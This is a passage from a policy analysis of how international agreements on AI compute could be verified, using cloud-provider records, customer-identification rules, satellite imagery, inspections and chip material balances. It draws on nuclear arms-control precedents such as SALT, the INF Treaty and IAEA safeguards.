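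Chinese companies probably rent a large amount of computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's central estimate is about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of all the computing power available to these companies. Even a thorough satellite survey of China would miss these chips, and a survey of the countries where they are located would attribute them to someone else.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but generally don't stop a Chinese company from using the same chips over the internet. The House passed a bill in September 2024 that would have extended the controls to remote access, but the Senate didn't approve it before that Congress ended. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that cloud providers may need a licence if they know that a Chinese customer will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

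Local law may also limit what a government can learn from a foreign data centre. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' rules can conflict with American interests. It also reports that, after Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, Iran's state media claimed that Iranian forces had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Photographs of the building could not have confirmed or disproved this claim about its users.

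### What a cloud provider can know

The provider has much better information than an outsider, because it needs most of the terms in the training-run formula to write the bill.

| Item | From satellite images | From the provider's records |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Estimated from power, with the type often guessed | In the rental agreement |
| Duration | Earliest date the building was ready | Start and end of the rental |
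| Customer's share of the site | Not visible | In the rental agreement |
| Utilisation | Not visible | Often measurable from power use or chip monitoring |
| Purpose | Not visible | What the customer states, and clues from network traffic |

Suppose the records show that a customer rented 50,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The customer could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^26 operations, or between 1.5 and 3.1 × 10^26 at a utilisation of 20% to 40%. The high estimate is only twice the low one, compared with 94 times for the hypothetical site in the previous section.

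The provider has an exact record of the chips it rents out but knows much less about what they were doing. Customers may rent whole machines and install their own software, encrypt their data, and insist on contracts that forbid the provider from inspecting their work. Traffic between chips can suggest training, but the pattern is less clear for reinforcement learning. The customer named in the records may also be a reseller or a front company rather than the actual user.

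### Customer-identification rules

Several governments have proposed or adopted rules requiring cloud providers to check who their customers are, as banks must. India's rules, in force since 2022, require data centres and cloud providers to record customers' verified names and addresses, who owns them, the rental dates and the stated purpose, and to keep this information for at least five years. India wrote the rules to help investigate cyberattacks, so they set no threshold for AI training and don't require providers to record chip-hours.

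The United States has come close to requiring cloud providers to report large AI training runs by foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the department to add reporting on those who train large models. Its draft rule, published in January 2024, would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report certain large training runs within 15 days. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, but left his own 2021 order in place.

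Biden's order also had a gap for runs spread over several sites. Until the department wrote a better definition, a model counted as large only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the developer trained it on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak above 10^20 operations per second. A developer could have split a one-gigawatt run across forty 25-megawatt sites, each with a peak of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, and no provider would have had to report it.

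In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. The governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, places its duties on developers, as the EU's AI Act does.

Critics of these rules worry first about privacy. A rule that covers every foreign account makes cloud providers collect personal details from huge numbers of people who rent one small server, to find the few who rent thousands of AI chips. Some companies would rather leave a country than comply. In 2022 ExpressVPN, which sells private internet connections, removed its servers from India because rules there would have required it to keep records on its users.

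The other objections concern competition. American industry groups argued that foreign customers would move to providers in countries without such rules, and small providers would find the checks harder to afford than Amazon or Microsoft would. Providers may also compete with their own customers, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic in developing models. Detailed records of how Anthropic uses Colossus 2 could reveal when it had begun a large training run, and a rule requiring closer monitoring of customers would give SpaceXAI a reason or a pretext to collect them.

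A high threshold would answer much of the privacy objection, because very few customers rent 5,000 H100-equivalents for months at a time, and most of those are companies. But developers could easily avoid a threshold that each provider applies separately. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 30% utilisation. A developer could rent 4,000 from each of five providers and link them with the methods that Google and others have tested, and each provider would record only 2 × 10^25 operations. To catch this, a single body would have to combine the records of all five providers. It would then hold a list of every large AI developer's computing, including plans the developers keep secret from one another.

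## Satellite evidence alongside declarations and inspections

Even a body that held the records of every cloud provider would depend on what companies and governments chose to report. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear missiles. They first limited things that satellites could count and promised not to hide them. Later they also exchanged data and let each other's inspectors in.

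### Limits that a satellite could check

The first agreements on strategic nuclear weapons, signed in 1972 and known as SALT I, limited missile launchers instead of missiles or warheads. A missile can be hidden in a shed, but a silo takes many months to build and a missile submarine has to return to port, so each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or deliberately hide things from them. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, that the parties to nuclear arms agreements relied entirely on this kind of unilateral checking until 1987.

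Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators of SALT II, signed in 1979, wrote counting rules. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule could overcount, but neither side had to look inside a missile. The negotiators also wanted visible differences between bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles and those that didn't. The US Air Force added rounded fairings where the wings met the fuselage on B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

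A similar rule could work around the difficulty of identifying chips from above. A treaty could require all of a site's IT power to be counted as if it supplied the most efficient chips on the market, unless the owner let inspectors confirm that the chips were less efficient. Huawei's Horinger campus would then count as about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, which would give its owner a good reason to admit inspectors.

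### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because one missile found after the deadline is a violation and nobody has to know the total. But the missiles were mobile and could be kept indoors, so the treaty combined satellite photography with several other measures:

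1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with the dimensions of each type and photographs. In effect, each supplied the other with a site register and an interpretation key.
2. Inspectors visited the listed sites in 1988 to check the figures, and later watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also make 20 visits a year at short notice, a number that fell in stages to 10.
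3. Up to six times a year, either side could choose a base for longer-range mobile missiles, which the treaty still allowed, and ask the other to open the shelter roofs. The host had six hours to open them and bring out the missiles for satellites to photograph.
4. Inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gate of one missile factory in each country.

The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk near the Urals, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from the outside. Up to 30 American inspectors worked there at a time, for 13 years. Their work resembled cratology, but they could also look inside the containers. They checked vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20, and from 1990 they had an X-ray machine that could distinguish the two missiles inside their canisters. They could also ask the plant to open a few canisters each year.

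By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, had told the Senate in 1988 that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", and a disclosure in 1990 supported him. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria revealed that year that they had SS-23s, a banned type. The Soviet Union had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and left them out of its declaration. Two years of inspections and satellite photography had not revealed them.

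The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019 in a dispute over the range of a new Russian missile. The United States accused Russia of testing it beyond 500 kilometres, and Russia replied that its range was shorter. Images could not settle the dispute because a missile's range, like a chip's speed, is hard to judge from the outside.

Imagery worked in the INF Treaty because analysts knew from other measures where to look and what the objects were. Opening a data centre's roof would reveal little, but the gate monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant has a closer parallel in chip production. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 factories are essential to making AI chips. Inspectors at their gates could count finished wafers or chips before the owners spread them among thousands of buildings.

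### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Roughly once a year for each country, it compares three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the agency collects itself (mostly through inspections), and everything else, including news, scientific papers and what one state reports about another, according to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The agency also uses satellite images to evaluate state reports and plan inspections, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

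A state has to list all the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. The agency then draws up a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The balance should be zero but seldom is, because every measurement has some error. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel may handle 8 tonnes a year. An error of 1% is 80 kilograms, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a gap of 206 kilograms at its Tokai plant, about 3% of all the plutonium it should have extracted in 25 years. After more work on the figures, officials reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, attributing most of the original gap to plutonium lost in waste and to overestimates of how much the fuel had contained. There was no evidence of theft, but the balance alone could not have ruled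 it out. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and inspectors.

The agency's dispute with North Korea shows how the three kinds of information work together. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium at Yongbyon only once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images showed what appeared to be two undeclared waste storage sites, at least one of which North Korea had disguised with soil and trees. The agency's governing board viewed the images in February 1993, and the agency demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

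The images showed the inspectors where to go next, but the evidence contradicting the declaration came from the samples. Neither the images nor the samples could establish how much plutonium North Korea had, so the agency wanted to examine the waste.

### A material balance for chips

The same arithmetic can be applied to AI chips:

unexplained chips = chips made or imported − chips located − chips retired

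Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object that can carry a unique number, whereas plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. But a server leaves no trace after someone removes it from a data hall, unlike plutonium, whose traces inspectors can find years later.

Suppose a country has acquired a million H100-equivalents, and the other side has located 930,000 and believes 50,000 have been scrapped. That leaves 20,000 unaccounted for. The table gives invented but plausible errors for when the other side estimates everything from outside and for when it has factory records and inspectors.

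| | Estimate | Error from outside | Error with records and inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made or imported | 1,000,000 | ±50,000 | ±5,000 |
| Located | 930,000 | ±28,000 | ±4,700 |
| Retired | 50,000 | ±5,000 | ±2,500 |
| Unexplained | 20,000 | ±57,500 | ±7,300 |

If the errors are independent, the error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other three. Estimated from outside, the remainder is between minus 37,500 and 77,500 chips. A negative number of chips is impossible, so the low end only means that one of the totals is wrong. At the high end, a hidden site run for 100 days at 30% utilisation could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 4 × 10^26 with 8-bit ones. The analyst can't tell whether the country has no secret chips or enough for a training run at least twice California's threshold. With records and inspectors, the remainder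 is between about 13,000 and 27,000 chips, which the country would need to explain.

The outside errors in the table are smaller than an analyst should expect in practice. Even Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales were off by up to 15%. Its register covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so a worldwide balance drawn up today from public sources would leave more than half the total unexplained. Nearly all of that compute would be in ordinary data centres that nobody has listed.

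The balance also becomes less useful as the industry grows. With ten million chips and the same percentage errors, even the inspectors' margin would be about 73,000 chips. A cheat would also need fewer chips as training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

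Inspectors could not examine every chip, but a random sample would be enough to test a declared list. If 1% of the listed racks were missing or held different chips, checking 300 racks at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those racks. These checks would miss chips that were never on the list, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to reconstruct the history.

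Secret production would make the first total too low. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones. This puts a rough limit on how much secret production is likely.

### What the main proposals ask of satellites

Wasil and colleagues' early survey covers ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Five of them, including satellite imagery, need little or no consent from the suspected country. Three others are inspections, and the remaining two depend on chips that report their own location or use. Satellites have a smaller role in later proposals.

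| Proposal | Satellite images | Inspections | Chip records and monitoring hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A main method for finding hidden sites | Data centres, chip factories and developers | Promising, but may need more research |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Less reliable than tracking chips | Could begin at once, with chip counts and cameras | Mostly years away |
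| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Supplementary | Used to track chips and check equipment | Three of six layers of verification |
| Harack and colleagues | Show a site's rough scale and test declarations | An initial check of all hardware, then selected visits | Essential for checking what chips compute |
| Krawec | A subject for further research | One of three streams of information | Hardware lists, rated low in feasibility |

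*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains satellite imagery's secondary role by dividing verification into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are hidden ones. Satellite images bear mainly on the last question, and a determined state might still hide a data centre from them. A scheme is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check, because a cheat will exploit that one. Excellent satellite coverage is therefore little help if nobody can check what known chips are doing.

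The proposals disagree most sharply about how much to rely on people as sources of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions, though it calls their reliability unclear. Big AI projects involve many people. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. But Harack and colleagues don't think an important agreement should rest on personnel alone, because a government could give secret work to a few loyal people and keep inspectors away from them.

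The proposals also differ on how soon monitoring hardware could be ready. Harack and colleagues think devices placed outside the AI chips, for example in the network, might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. The most thorough network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, would require changes to some of the most advanced equipment in the building.

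*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, has the most ambitious timeline. It aims for a system built from existing parts and installed in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The taps would send the other side only hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about the data but would expose any later change to it. The other side could then pick hashes at random and demand that the owner test the matching data in a sealed room.

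Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Krawec rates hardware lists as hard to achieve because no international body has the power to demand them, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political will and finds simple inspections feasible immediately, so both could be right. The proposals are also not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and the Oxford report. Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and commented on the working draft. Their agreement that satellites should play a supporting part is the view of a small field. Nobody has tested a complete scheme on a real data centre.

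How much satellites can contribute depends largely on what an agreement limits. The working draft argues that knowing a model's total training compute would reveal too little, because a treaty might forbid particular uses of a model or require tests before its release. It calls for enough evidence to identify every calculation, which no satellite could supply. But one of the violations Wasil and colleagues consider is a data centre larger than the agreed size. Such a limit would be closer to SALT I, which restricted what satellites at the time could count.

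### Large sites and small ones

A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces and releases nearly all of it as heat. Building one takes a large workforce, special equipment and usually more than a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers even 100,000 H100s in one place, drawing about a tenth of a gigawatt, likely to be detectable. Trying to hide a site can also create new evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an underwater data centre, which might escape satellites but would probably involve one of the few companies that have built them. Burying a site would cost more and involve more people who could reveal it.

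Smaller sites are harder to identify because they look like ordinary data centres. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data centre power still went to work other than AI in 2024. A site with 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 6 megawatts, would not stand out among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a government determined to cheat could easily afford the 30% extra cost of splitting a large run among twenty groups of this size. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that distributed training will work almost as well as training in one place, so their scheme has to cover small data centres too.

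Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about thermal images, because the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask. Their argument is convincing for a gigawatt site. For a 6-megawatt site, the analyst also has to tell its heat apart from that of an ordinary data centre or factory, and they list dispersed sites as an important limitation.

History gives some support to both sides. Harack and colleagues cite the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which needed no inspectors because governments thought it impossible to hide a fleet. Nobody hid one, but some governments lied about their ships. Foreign observers could see the German battleship *Bismarck* but had no way to weigh it. Germany told Britain that it displaced 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, when the true figure was over 41,000.

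Analysts can also fail to recognise a large site in satellite images. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American satellites photographed Tarmiya, where Iraq was secretly enriching uranium with electromagnets. Analysts were not looking for this method, which the United States had given up after the Second World War. The site also lacked the security fence they expected around a nuclear plant, the same clue that had misled interpreters at Bejucal. After the war, inspectors worked out what the site was for.

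Twelve years later, analysts made the opposite mistake. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the UN Security Council a satellite picture of an Iraqi bunker with a truck beside it. He called the truck a "signature item", a decontamination vehicle for chemical weapons. Iraq turned out to have no chemical weapons stockpile. A presidential commission later found that analysts had relied heavily on such trucks, which also had ordinary uses, and that some of the apparent increase in activity at suspected sites may have come from satellites photographing them more often. Iraq's record of obstructing inspectors had made the pictures look more suspicious, but Harack and colleagues attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose his security services.

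*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs, and recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and finally partial penalties. If one side saw an undeclared hall with rows of chillers in a satellite image, it would first ask the other side what the hall was. If the answer was unconvincing, it would ask to send someone inside.
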